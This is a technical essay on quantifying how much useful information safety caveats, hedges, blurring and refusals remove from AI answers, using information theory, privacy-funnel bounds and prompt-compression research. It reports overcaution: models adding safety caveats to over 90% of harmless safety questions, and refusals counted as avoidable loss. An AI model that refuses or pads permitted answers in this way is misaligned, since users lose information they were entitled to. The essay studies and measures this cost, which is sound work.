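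Frankel and Kamenica call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions: news never contains a negative amount of information, news that doesn't change beliefs contains none, and the order in which someone reads several pieces of news doesn't change the average total. KL divergence is valid because it equals the value of news to someone who states probabilities and receives a payoff equal to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. Squared distance between beliefs is also valid, but ordinary distance isn't, and neither is any other measure that satisfies the usual mathematical rules for a distance. A bit is therefore a proper unit of value for one kind of decision, but many other measures are just as valid for other kinds.

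An evaluator who doesn't know what users will decide still has a reason to prefer measuring the loss in bits, at least for rewritten answers. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and Z comes from X alone, a loss of b bits can lower the average payoff by at most about √(0.35b), whatever the decision. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which uses KL divergence to limit how much two distributions can disagree about the probability of any event. Losing 0.01 bits can lower the average payoff by at most 0.06, but losing 1 bit could lower it by anything from 0 to 0.59. *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) similarly defends log loss because it comes with guarantees for other loss measures. A small loss in bits is therefore good evidence that caution did little harm, but a large loss is only a reason to look at the decisions involved.

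### When bits do equal value

Some people really do gain in proportion to bits. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagines a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over a private wire while bets are still open. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler can stake everything and double the money each time. If it is sometimes wrong, staking everything eventually leads to ruin, so Kelly has the gambler stake a fixed fraction of the current capital. When the wire is right with probability q, the best fraction is 2q − 1, and the capital then grows at a long-run rate of

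G = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

doublings per bet. This is exactly the number of bits that the wire conveys about each game. Kelly shows that the same holds for any number of outcomes at fair odds. If the odds are unfair but the bookmaker takes no cut, the wire still adds its number of bits to the growth rate.

With a wire that is right 89% of the time, the gambler stakes 78% of the capital on each bet, and the capital grows by half a doubling per bet, or a factor of 32 over ten typical bets. If a cautious operator degrades the wire so that it is right 80% of the time, growth falls to 0.28 doublings per bet, and ten typical bets multiply the capital by about 7. The growth rate and the number of bits the wire supplies per bet both fall by 44%.

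The two answers in the car example are also equally valuable under these rules. If bets on the four faults paid four to one, including the stake, a gambler using either answer would double their capital per bet in the long run. The growth would be steady with the narrowed list, but the named fault would bring frequent gains and occasional heavy losses.

The match between bits and money depends on reinvestment. Kelly considers a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should back the outcome with the highest expected return. On even-money games, his average profit is 78 cents with the better wire and 60 cents with the degraded one, a fall of only 23%. In the car example, a bettor earns an average of $1.00 per bet with the narrowed list and $2.24 with the named fault, although both supply the same number of bits.

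Most questions to a chatbot are closer to the one-dollar bet. Someone asking about a painkiller makes one choice with a limited range of outcomes and can't reinvest the result. An investor who uses a chatbot's answers to place a long series of bets comes much closer to Kelly's conditions. Kelly was also wary of assuming that bits measure value. Some engineers had been designing radar detectors to maximise the rate of information, which he called unjustified without further analysis.

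### Caveats that appear in every answer

Suppose a model ends every medical answer by noting that it is not a doctor and that the user should ask a pharmacist. A reader could delete the note and recover the full answer, so adding it is a reversible transformation. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that such transformations don't change mutual information, so I(U;Z) = I(U;X) and the caveat removes no information. It also adds none, because someone who knows that the note is always there learns nothing from seeing it again.

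Real safety caveats can be so common that their presence conveys little. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 50 harmless questions on safety topics, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. The answers included a safety caveat 90.8% of the time when the user gave no identity, 94.4% when the user claimed to be a physician, and 99.2% when the user claimed to be a patient. Even if the models omitted caveats on exactly the safest questions, the presence or absence of a caveat that appears 90.8% of the time could convey at most 0.44 bits. At 99.2%, the limit is 0.07 bits. These questions all concerned real dangers, so the rates are weak evidence about caveats on ordinary questions. A caveat can still contain useful information, such as the fact that the mixture gives off a toxic gas, but the evaluator should then count it as part of the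 answer's content.

A fixed caveat takes readers' time and attention. At 250 words a minute, a 40-word caveat takes about ten seconds to read, or roughly 2,700 hours over a million answers. If the extra text made one reader in ten give up before reaching the dosing gap, the information readers took in would fall from 2 bits to 1.8 on average. Mutual information doesn't capture this loss of usable information. Economists model the effort that attention requires, and Frankel and Kamenica distinguish these models from measures of benefit. The best-known models make the effort proportional to the expected fall in entropy. They would also miss the effort of reading a fixed caveat, since reading it reduces no uncertainty, so an evaluator would need to measure reading time or missed facts directly.

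Caveats can also change what people believe. An ideal reader would ignore a note that the model adds to every answer, and so would lose no information. A newcomer who doesn't know the note is standard may take it as a sign that this particular answer is doubtful. If a correct and certain figure of four hours then seems only 70% likely, the newcomer's log loss rises from zero to 0.51 bits, about a quarter of the information the answer could have given.

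It isn't clear how much disclaimers affect people's trust. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages of advice about finance, medicine or AI. Each passage had no disclaimer, a plain or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top, and half the passages also contained persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend". After each passage, people rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted it, how likely it was to be correct, and how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Average trust across the 378 usable ratings was 3.94.

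| Disclaimer | Average reported influence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| Plain text at the end | 3.23 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |
| Bold text at the end | 3.40 |

The differences between placements were not statistically significant. People reported a moderate influence from disclaimers even for passages that had none, so most of each score must reflect how people use the scale. The disclaimers themselves account for at most 0.28 points. The results compare trust between topics (medicine scored highest, at 4.15) and between persuasive and neutral wording, but not between passages with and without a disclaimer, so they don't show whether disclaimers lower trust.

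Todkar also describes a "transparency paradox", in which some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. The evidence comes from written comments by a small, highly educated group, so it justifies testing for the effect but doesn't show how large it is. If the effect is real, a fixed caveat could make people more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

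### Hedges that express real uncertainty

A hedge that appears only when the answer is doubtful can give the reader information that the plain answer leaves out. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, with yes and no equally likely to be correct, and is right 80% of the time. Each answer then conveys 0.28 bits. If half the answers are 95% reliable and the other half 65%, and the model adds "I'm not sure" to the less reliable half, the average rises to 0.39 bits, even though the yes-or-no answers are the same. This gain doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the hedge draws on the model's evidence about its own reliability, which the plain answer didn't include.

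A hedge such as "I'm not sure" counts as safety hedging only if the model adds it out of caution, but the same words could also come from real doubt or habit. Checking whether hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones shows how much information the hedge carries.

Sadi and colleagues provide figures for this. They put 142 factual questions to the same five models, both in full and with a key detail missing, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters divided the answers between them, with some overlap, marking each as right or wrong and recording whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". Nobody had asked the models to express uncertainty. Leaving out requests for clarification and refusals, the reported percentages imply these counts:

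| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 200 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 969 | 40.2% |
| All answers | 518 | 651 | 1,169 | 44.3% |

A reader starts with 0.991 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and learning whether it contains a hedge reduces this to 0.967 bits on average. This supplies about 0.023 bits per answer, just over 2% of what a perfect warning would supply. The study itself summarizes the result with an AUROC of 0.56, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more cautious wording than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 would mean that the wording gives no information about which answer is wrong. Three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

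Hedges appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that chance could explain, even though the missing details should have made the models more tentative. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions. When they did answer, they rarely mentioned that they had guessed what the question was about.

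The figure of 0.023 bits is probably a little low, because the raters did not count words like "likely" and "generally" as hedges. On the answers they both scored, the raters also agreed poorly about the wording at first (Cohen's kappa of 0.50), and agreed perfectly only after they reread the definitions and scored that column again. The signal is very weak, and correcting for these problems probably wouldn't make it strong.

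A hedge that supplies only 0.023 bits can still be useful. Suppose the user gains 1 point by acting on a right answer and loses 1 by acting on a wrong one. A user who acts on every answer gains an average of 0.114 points per answer. A user who skips the hedged answers avoids 128 errors but misses 72 right answers, which raises the average to 0.162, or 42% more. If acting on a wrong answer lost the user 3 points, even the unhedged answers would be too unreliable to use, and the hedge would have no value. It would also have no value if errors did so little harm that the user should act on every answer.

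### Matching the wording to the odds

Instructions can make hedges more informative. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) first measured how confident different wordings sound. Four language models wrote statements, and five paid workers rated the confidence of each of 10,000 of them from 0 to 100. After discarding unreliable ratings, the researchers kept 1,622 statements for testing and trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when simply asked for a score.

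They then used this small model to score answers to factual questions, with and without an instruction to hedge when uncertain. The results below cover three of the models and two of the question sets. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident the answers sound and how often they are right, so lower is better.

| Model and question set | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, told to hedge | Calibration error, no instruction | Calibration error, told to hedge |
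|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5-mini, PopQA | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-oss-120b, SimpleQA | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| GPT-oss-120b, PopQA | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-235B, SimpleQA | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-235B, PopQA | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Both measures improved in every row. Tao and colleagues counted a reply such as "I don't know" as an answer with zero confidence, so part of the improvement may come from models declining more questions instead of choosing better words. For the same reason, the AUROC figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.56 in *Wrong with Confidence*. GPT-oss-120b still sounded far too confident on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, after the instruction.

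AUROC depends on whether wrong answers sound less confident than right ones, while calibration depends on whether the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. A model that always sounded 90% sure when it was 60% reliable, and 70% sure when it was 30% reliable, would have poor calibration, but a reader who knew this pattern could work out the true reliability from the wording and lose no information. Most readers don't know a model's pattern, so calibration matters a great deal to them. In the figures from Sadi and colleagues, unhedged answers were right about 60% of the time. A reader who took them to be 95% reliable would incur an extra 0.81 bits of log loss on each, about 35 times the information the hedges supply to an ideal reader.

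*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites answers to correct how confident they sound. The system estimates how confident a reply sounds, allowing for differences between readers, and adjusts that estimate to match how often similar replies turned out to be right. It then looks up phrases that convey the adjusted confidence and has a language model work them into the reply. In tests on five open models and three question sets, calibration improved by up to 58%, and a measure of how much readers would have to revise their beliefs on learning the truth improved by up to 66%. Language models rather than people rated how confident each phrase in the lookup list sounds, so the system may be less accurate for human readers.

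In its basic form, this correction adds no information for an ideal reader. It shifts every confidence level up or down by a fixed, reversible rule, so hedges that carried 0.023 bits before would carry no more afterwards. The system can add information when it estimates confidence from something other than the wording, such as the probabilities the model gave to its own words or how consistent its answers are over repeated attempts. Yeh and colleagues support both options.

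Models struggle to choose the right words even when they have the right numbers. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of simulated predictions and asked them to describe each with one of seven likelihood phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven phrases for how certain the prediction was. The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same input again, but their choices often didn't follow the order of the underlying numbers, especially for certainty. Giving them the exact figures didn't solve this. Most of the models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, but one was GPT-5.4.

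The predictions covered topics from cancer and drug reactions to restaurants and hikes to see the northern lights, and the topic alone could affect how well the wording matched the numbers. A hedge in a medical answer may therefore partly reflect the topic, so an evaluator should compare hedges with errors separately for sensitive and ordinary questions before concluding that the hedges are informative.

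## Computing the smallest loss that a safety limit requires

An evaluator who finds that caution removed 1 bit of useful information can't tell from that figure whether the model was too cautious. It may be impossible to withhold the hazardous information without losing that much, or a better answer might have withheld it and lost nothing useful. To judge the model, the evaluator needs to know the smallest loss possible under the same safety limit.

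Research on privacy comes close to the right calculation. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, consider someone who wants to share data, X, with an analyst but keep a related fact, S, private. The person alters X to produce Z and releases only Z. The privacy funnel is the problem of finding the alteration that leaks least while still disclosing at least R bits of the data:

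minimise I(S;Z) subject to I(X;Z) ≥ R.

Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues (2015), in *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints*, turn this round. They fix the leakage and maximise the disclosure:

maximise I(X;Z) subject to I(S;Z) ≤ ε.

Their version suits hedging better, because a safety policy sets the limit and the model then has to be as useful as it can. But it still counts every bit of X as useful, including details the user doesn't care about. Putting the useful variable, U, in place of X in the quantity to maximise gives

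F(ε) = max I(U;Z), over all ways of producing Z from X with I(S;Z) ≤ ε.

Here ε is the safety limit in bits. The cautious answer depends on the useful and hazardous facts only through the full answer, which information theorists write as (U,S) → X → Z. Plotting F(ε) for every ε gives a frontier, the best usefulness attainable at each level of safety. (Studies of whole models use a different frontier, of reward against KL divergence.)

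The privacy funnel tries to keep everything except S, while the information bottleneck, with S as its relevant variable, would do the opposite. *Deep Privacy Funnel Model* (2024) describes a combined problem, with one limit on leakage and another on I(X;Z). Dropping the limit on I(X;Z) leaves the problem above, which does not restrict the length of a cautious answer.

Makhdoumi and colleagues also justify measuring leakage in bits. They consider an adversary who forms beliefs about S to minimise a bounded cost function, and prove that reading Z lowers that cost by at most a constant times the square root of I(S;Z). Capping leakage in bits therefore limits how much any such adversary can gain, though the limit is sometimes loose. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound given earlier allows a leak of 0.1 bits to raise a misuser's average payoff by up to 0.19.

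### Required and avoidable loss

Adding and subtracting F(ε) splits the measured loss in two:

I(U;X) − I(U;Z) = [I(U;X) − F(ε)] + [F(ε) − I(U;Z)].

The first bracket is the required loss, which even the best answer within the safety limit would incur. The second is the avoidable loss, which the limit does not require. Neither can be negative if Z comes from X alone and stays within the limit. A negative avoidable loss means that the answer leaked more than the limit allows or drew on facts outside X.

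Suppose users ask about many cleaning products, and want to know whether each one damages wood and whether it gives off poisonous gas when mixed with another common cleaner. Both are yes-or-no facts with even odds, and they are independent, so the full answer for each product conveys 2 bits. The safety policy treats the fact about gas as hazardous and permits no leakage of it, so ε = 0.

A model that answers only the question about wood conveys 1 bit and leaks nothing. No permitted answer can convey more, because someone who already knew about the gas would have only 1 bit left to learn. The required loss is therefore 1 bit. A refusal loses 2 bits, 1 of which is avoidable.

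The same reasoning gives an upper limit on F(ε) in general. An answer's information about U can't exceed what it leaks about S plus what it would add for someone who already knew S. For a lower limit, imagine a model that gives the full answer to a random share of requests and refuses the rest. Its usefulness and its leakage both shrink in proportion to that share. Together, for any ε up to I(S;X),

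ε × I(U;X) / I(S;X) ≤ F(ε) ≤ ε + I(U;X|S).

Asoodeh and colleagues give these limits for the case where U is the whole of X, and the arguments carry over to any U. An evaluator can use the limits to bracket the required loss without finding the best answer. The frontier never curves upwards, because a model can always choose between two policies at random, so each extra bit of permitted leakage adds at most as much usefulness as the one before.

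For language models, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) proved in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that defences which limit the leakage of impermissible information inevitably reduce usefulness to some extent.

In the cleaning example, suppose the model says only that the product either damages wood or gives off gas, but not both. On its own, this statement leaks nothing about the gas and conveys 1 bit about the pair of facts, so it scores as highly as a straight answer about wood. Yet it is useless to someone who only wants to protect a table, and anyone who has tried the product on wood can work out whether it gives off gas. A limit on I(S;Z) assumes that readers have no relevant knowledge of their own. If they might, the evaluator should limit what the answer leaks to a reader who already has that knowledge.

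### When the useful fact is also evidence about the hazard

The facts were easy to separate because they were independent. Suppose instead that the user asks only whether a product contains bleach, and that yes and no are equally likely. The useful variable and the full answer X are then the same fair bit. The hazardous variable S is whether the product gives off dangerous gas in a particular mixture. S is X flipped with probability 0.11, so the two match 89% of the time. The full answer conveys 1 useful bit and leaks 0.5 bits about S. Suppose the policy permits an average leakage of 0.1 bits.

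One way to comply is to give the full answer to a random 20% of requests and refuse the rest, regardless of the truth about the product. On average, the model then leaks exactly 0.1 bits (20% of 0.5) and conveys 0.20 useful bits.

The other way is to blur every answer. To leak 0.1 bits each time, the answer has to be wrong about bleach 26.4% of the time. A model can do this without lying by saying "products of this type usually contain bleach", if such statements are right 73.6% of the time. A blurred answer conveys 1 − h(0.264) ≈ 0.17 useful bits.

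A policy that either answers or refuses keeps slightly more information than one that blurs its answers, for the same average leakage. No policy can keep more at that leakage, and the proof uses Mrs. Gerber's lemma, a result from 1973.

Take any answer the user might receive, and let v be the uncertainty about bleach that remains after reading it, between 0 and 1 bit. Let h⁻¹(v) be the matching chance, at most one half, that the user's best guess is wrong. The same guess is wrong about the gas when exactly one of two things happens: the guess is wrong about bleach, or the gas fails to match the bleach. Writing a∗b for a(1−b) + b(1−a), the remaining uncertainty about the gas is

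g(v) = h(0.11 ∗ h⁻¹(v)).

If the user is certain about bleach, g(0) = h(0.11) = 0.5. If the user has learned nothing, g(1) = 1. Mrs. Gerber's lemma is equivalent to the statement that g is convex, meaning that its graph sags below the straight line joining any two of its points. The line joining the two ends is 0.5 + 0.5v, so g(v) ≤ 0.5 + 0.5v for every answer. Averaging over all the answers gives

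H(S|Z) ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 H(U|Z).

Both variables start with 1 bit of uncertainty, so subtracting each side from 1 gives

I(S;Z) ≥ 0.5 I(U;Z).

Each bit of useful information therefore leaks at least half a bit. If leakage is capped at 0.1 bits, usefulness cannot exceed 0.20 bits. A policy of either answering fully or refusing reaches this limit because it leaves users either certain or completely ignorant, and the curve touches the line only at those two ends.

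Cheng (2014), in *Generalization of Mrs. Gerber's Lemma*, gives a short proof that g is convex for any flip probability p between 0 and ½, including the 0.11 used above. A function is convex if its second derivative is never negative. Cheng finds a simpler expression with the same sign as the second derivative of g, and shows that it is concave in p and nonnegative at p = 0 and p = ½. A concave function that is nonnegative at both ends of an interval is also nonnegative between them, so the second derivative of g is never negative.

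Convexity also shows that, of all the policies that leak exactly 0.1 bits, uniform blurring conveys the least about bleach. The average of a convex function is at least its value at the average, so H(S|Z) ≥ g(H(U|Z)), with equality when every answer leaves the user equally uncertain, as uniform blurring does. *Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) expresses this through the two optimisation problems. With S as the relevant variable, blurring solves the information bottleneck, while answering or refusing solves the privacy funnel. An evaluator who used the bottleneck's solution to design cautious answers would therefore convey the least useful information for the leakage allowed.

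They also show that the funnel can need one more kind of answer than X has possible values, whereas the bottleneck never does. In the bleach example, the extra answer is the refusal, in addition to "yes" and "no".

#### Refusals that carry information

The straight-line relation holds only when the two answers are equally likely. Asoodeh and colleagues prove that random refusal is not the best policy when one answer is more common. If only 20% of products contain bleach, with the same 11% mismatch and 0.1-bit cap, random refusal keeps 0.215 bits of useful information. Asoodeh and Calmon's formula gives a maximum of 0.248 bits, about 15% more.

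To reach this maximum, the model never confirms that a product contains bleach. It confirms that a product is bleach-free for 64% of the bleach-free products and refuses in all other cases. After a refusal, the probability that the product contains bleach rises from 20% to 41%, so refusals give information to both legitimate users and misusers. An evaluator who counts every refusal as zero bits would mismeasure both the policy's usefulness and its leakage. The same mistake could matter for real chatbots, because they don't refuse at random.

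#### Measuring success by correct guesses

With even odds, the advantage of answering or refusing over blurring also depends on measuring in bits rather than by how often people guess correctly.

| Policy | Legitimate user guesses right about bleach | Misuser guesses right about gas |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 20% of requests, refuse the rest | 60% | 58% |
| Blur every answer | 74% | 68% |

Both policies leak the same number of bits, but blurring helps both people more. Under any policy, the misuser's gain over a coin toss is 78% of the legitimate user's gain. If the cap applied to the misuser's success rate instead, every policy that reached the cap would be equally useful, and blurring would have no avoidable loss.

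Asoodeh and Calmon argue for replacing mutual information with measures such as the chance of a correct guess. They point out that mutual information is justified mainly for long runs of independent cases, while the chance of a correct guess has a clear meaning for a single case. That seems a good reason to report both when a misuser needs to get the hazardous information right only once.

### Average caps and per-answer caps

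Under the answer-or-refuse policy, four users in five learn nothing and the fifth receives the full 0.5 bits about the hazard. A policy-maker might reasonably object that the policy was supposed to prevent that answer. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) makes a similar point about privacy, that a guarantee about the average doesn't distinguish one outcome from another and may be too weak where requirements are strict, as in healthcare. *Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (2012) defines both an average and a maximum information leakage, and *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access* (2022) analyses limits of both kinds.

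A per-answer cap limits the KL divergence between the reader's new and old beliefs about S for each answer, instead of limiting its average:

D(p(S|z) ‖ p(S)) ≤ ε for every answer z that the model ever gives.

If each answer is capped at 0.1 bits, the full answer breaks the rule no matter how rarely the model gives it. Every permitted answer leaves at least 0.9 bits of uncertainty about the gas. It therefore leaves the user with at least a 26.4% chance of being wrong about bleach, so it can convey at most 0.17 useful bits. Blurring reaches this maximum, so it becomes the best policy.

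| Policy | Useful bits | Average leakage | Largest leakage from one answer | Avoidable loss, average cap | Avoidable loss, per-answer cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the full answer | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Answer 20%, refuse the rest | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | Not permitted |
| Blur every answer | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Always refuse | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

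Switching to the per-answer cap raises the required loss from 0.80 to 0.83 bits. The blurring policy's avoidable loss therefore falls by 0.03 bits, although its answers haven't changed. A reported avoidable loss means little without the cap, its type and the choice of S.

Repeated questions weaken both policies. If the model decides independently each time whether to refuse, someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting the full answer, and the average leakage rises from 0.10 to 0.45 bits. If each blurred answer has a new error, averaging the answers would tend to cancel the errors out. A cap meant to protect against persistent users should treat everything one person reads as a single Z.

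### Beyond small examples

F(ε) is much harder to find when there are many possible answers. Leakage is a convex function of the probabilities with which a model turns full answers into cautious ones, so the set of permitted policies is convex, which helps the search. But usefulness is also convex, and maximising a convex function over this set can lead to many local maxima, so a search may stop at one that isn't the best policy.

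Makhdoumi and colleagues face the same difficulty with the privacy funnel and settle for a greedy algorithm. It starts by releasing the data exactly, so that each value of X has its own output. It then repeatedly merges the two outputs whose merger reduces leakage most, as long as at least R bits of disclosure remain. Merging outputs is much like making an answer more general, as when "4 hours" and "6 hours" both become "several times a day".

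They tried the method on 1994 US census data, treating age and income as private and releasing altered records of age, gender and education. They also searched for the most leakage possible at each level of disclosure, to see how badly a careless design could do. Either search can miss the true extreme. Because the algorithm only merges outputs, it can't find a policy that chooses at random whether to answer or refuse.

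#### Prompt compression

The closest precedent for computing such a limit with language models comes from prompt compression, which shortens a model's input to save time and money. Developers had built several methods without knowing how close they came to the best possible result. Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024) worked out that limit in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* and compared existing methods with it.

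In the prompt-compression set-up, a compressor replaces a long prompt with a shorter one, and a fixed language model uses the short prompt to answer a query. The rate is the length of the short prompt divided by the length of the original. The distortion is the error in the model's answer, for instance its log loss on the correct answer. The distortion-rate function gives the lowest average distortion at each average rate. It is the inverse of the rate-distortion function, with length in place of mutual information.

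Fixing the model that reads the prompt makes the problem much simpler, because each short version of a prompt then has a known length and distortion. The only unknowns are how often the compressor uses each version. Average length and average distortion are both sums of these frequencies multiplied by fixed numbers, so minimising one while limiting the other is a linear program, which computers solve routinely. However, this program has a variable for every pair of prompt and short version, so it quickly becomes too large to solve directly.

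Nagle and colleagues therefore solve the dual, an equivalent problem that puts a price λ on length:

D*(R) = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λR + Σₓ minₘ [Dₓₘ + λRₓₘ] }.

Here x indexes the prompts and m indexes the short versions of each. Dₓₘ and Rₓₘ are the distortion and rate of version m, weighted by how common the prompt is. For a given penalty per unit of length, the best version of each prompt is the one with the lowest sum of distortion and length penalty.

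Suppose one prompt has three versions. The complete text has a distortion of 0.2, a version half as long has 0.4, and a version a tenth as long has 1.2. Going from the shortest version to the half-length one reduces distortion by 0.8 and adds 0.4 of the full length, which is a reduction of 2 per unit of length. Going from the half-length version to the complete text reduces distortion by only 0.4 per unit. If each unit of length adds a fixed penalty to the distortion, the shortest version has the lowest total when the penalty is above 2, the half-length version when it is between 0.4 and 2, and the complete text when it is below 0.4.

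If the average length may be at most 30% of the original, the maximum occurs at λ = 2, where the formula gives −0.6 + 1.4 = 0.8. The compressor can achieve this by using the half-length and tenth-length versions equally often. The algorithm finds the maximum for many prompts at once. It plots each prompt's versions by length and distortion, keeps those on the lower-left edge of the plot, and checks only the values of λ at which the best version of some prompt changes.

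Nagle and colleagues first tested this on strings of 4 to 10 zeros and ones, with seven queries such as how many ones a string contains or whether it is a palindrome. Most existing compression methods were far from the limit. Methods that ignored the query were at a disadvantage because different queries need different parts of the string. The researchers adapted one method to use the query and to cut some prompts more than others. It was the only method to beat the best possible compressor that ignores the query, and it matched the overall limit on one of the seven queries.

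On ten ordinary English prompts with four queries each, the gap was large for every method. The best compression that took account of the query used about 70% fewer tokens (the words or word parts that models process) than the original prompts, and still led to much better answers. A real language model can do better with less information, although an ideal reader never could. A cautious answer that leaves out distracting detail might likewise help some human readers, in which case the loss of usable information would be negative.

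The limit probably exaggerates the room for improvement. Nagle and colleagues computed it from the test examples, with the correct answers known. Unlike any real method, the ideal compressor could therefore choose whichever fragment happened to make the model give the right answer.

#### Why open-ended answers are harder

An evaluator could set up hedging in the same way, using one fixed model to stand in for the legitimate user, another for the misuser, and a list of candidate cautious answers to each question. Each candidate would have a usefulness score and a leakage score, and finding the best policy would be a linear program that penalizes leakage instead of length. But the fixed models wouldn't be updated to reflect what a refusal implies under the chosen policy, so this calculation would miss leaks like the one in the bleach example, where refusing made bleach more likely.

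Listing the candidates is a bigger obstacle. Nagle and colleagues' main model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so even a three-token prompt has about a billion shorter versions, and the model has to process every one. They reduced the number by considering only versions made by deleting tokens from the original, which hardly changed the limit for the strings of zeros and ones. A 15-token prompt then has 32,768 versions, but a 100-token prompt still has about 10³⁰.

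For long stories, the search covered only part of the possibilities, using about 4,000 model calls per prompt. The result is a loss that some compressor can achieve, but the smallest possible loss may be much lower. Among compressors that ignore the query, some existing methods did better than this approximation at most rates. When the search took the query into account, it still did much better than existing methods.

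The smallest loss is even harder to compute for cautious answers, because a model can generalise, reorder, explain or add a warning as well as delete words. A search over deletions would never turn "leave at least four hours" into "several times a day". Scoring is also less certain because an open-ended question, unlike a palindrome query, doesn't have one correct answer. An evaluator has to choose U and S and then estimate how much each candidate conveys about both.

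A partial search can still prove that some loss was avoidable, because every permitted answer that the evaluator tests gives a lower bound on F(ε). Suppose a model's cautious answers convey 1.0 useful bit on average, and alternative answers made from the same full answers convey 1.6 within the same cap. Then at least 0.6 bits of the model's loss were avoidable, even if the exact frontier is unknown. If the search finds nothing better, the loss might still be avoidable, because there may be a better answer among the untested candidates.

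## Estimating the bits lost from real answers

The calculations so far started from known probabilities. Real answers are text, so an evaluator has to estimate how much information each one gives a reader. The most direct method is to ask a reader a question with a known answer and measure how much the text improves the reader's prediction. If no such question captures the text's purpose, a language model can estimate how much information one text contains about another, but those estimates are harder to interpret and easier to distort.

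### Testing a reader with checkable questions

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, describe how people often use long answers. Someone makes an open-ended request, reads the reply and later faces a narrower question, for which they judge how likely each possible answer is. Band and colleagues built such cases by taking questions from an existing dataset and having a language model turn each into a request for a paragraph on the subject. An evaluator can use the same arrangement to compare a full answer, X, with a cautious answer, Z:

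1. Choose multiple-choice questions that have known answers and that a legitimate user would want to settle. Do this before seeing any replies.
2. Turn each question into a broader request, and collect a full and a cautious answer to it.
3. Record the probability that a reader gives to each option before reading anything, after reading only X, and after reading only Z. Use different people for the two versions, or fresh sessions of a model.
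4. Score each set of probabilities by the base-2 logarithm of the probability on the correct option. The gain from an answer is the score after reading it minus the score before.
5. Average the gains over all the questions, subtract the average for Z from the average for X, and put a confidence interval on the difference.

If r(u|X) and r(u|Z) are the probabilities that the reader gives to the correct option u after reading each version, then

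estimated loss = average of log₂ [r(u|X) / r(u|Z)].

The reader's probabilities from before reading the answer cancel out of this formula. The evaluator still needs them to express the loss as a share of the information the full answer gave, and to spot questions the reader could already answer.

Suppose a reader starts out thinking the four options for a question are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. After reading the full answer, the reader assigns 97% to one option and 1% to each of the others. After reading the cautious answer instead, the reader assigns 70% to one option and 10% to each of the others. Suppose also that the favoured option is right 97% of the time with the full answer and 70% of the time with the cautious one.

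| What the reader sees | Reader's probabilities | Gain if the favoured option is right | Gain if it is wrong | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 97/1/1/1 | 1.96 bits | −4.64 bits | 1.76 bits |
| Cautious answer | 70/10/10/10 | 1.49 bits | −1.32 bits | 0.64 bits |
| Refusal | 25/25/25/25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cautious answer loses about 1.1 bits, or 63% of what the full answer gave. *KnowledgeGain* (2026), which tests how much people learn from science news, measures the change in readers' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. By that measure, the full answer here adds 72 percentage points and the cautious answer adds 45, a loss of only 38%. The refusal scores zero because it leaves the reader's probabilities unchanged. Some refusals do change them, so the evaluator should show refusals to the reader too.

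In this example, if an editor made the cautious answer from the full one, the loss varies between questions with a standard deviation of about 1.5 bits. The 95% interval is then the average plus or minus about 0.3 bits with 100 questions, or about 0.15 bits with 400. Questions or repeated answers that belong to the same request aren't independent, so the evaluator should treat the request as the unit when computing the interval. The evaluator should also set a minimum probability in advance, such as 0.1%, because a reader who gives the truth a probability of zero would make the average infinite.

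A language model can stand in for a human reader at low cost, but it may know the answer beforehand. If it is already 97% sure of the gap between doses, the measured loss from a refusal would be almost zero, even though a person who didn't know the gap would lose nearly all of that information. *KnowledgeGain* reports a normalised version of its measure because high starting scores leave little room to improve. A better remedy for model readers is to ask about an invented medicine whose leaflet only the answering model has seen.

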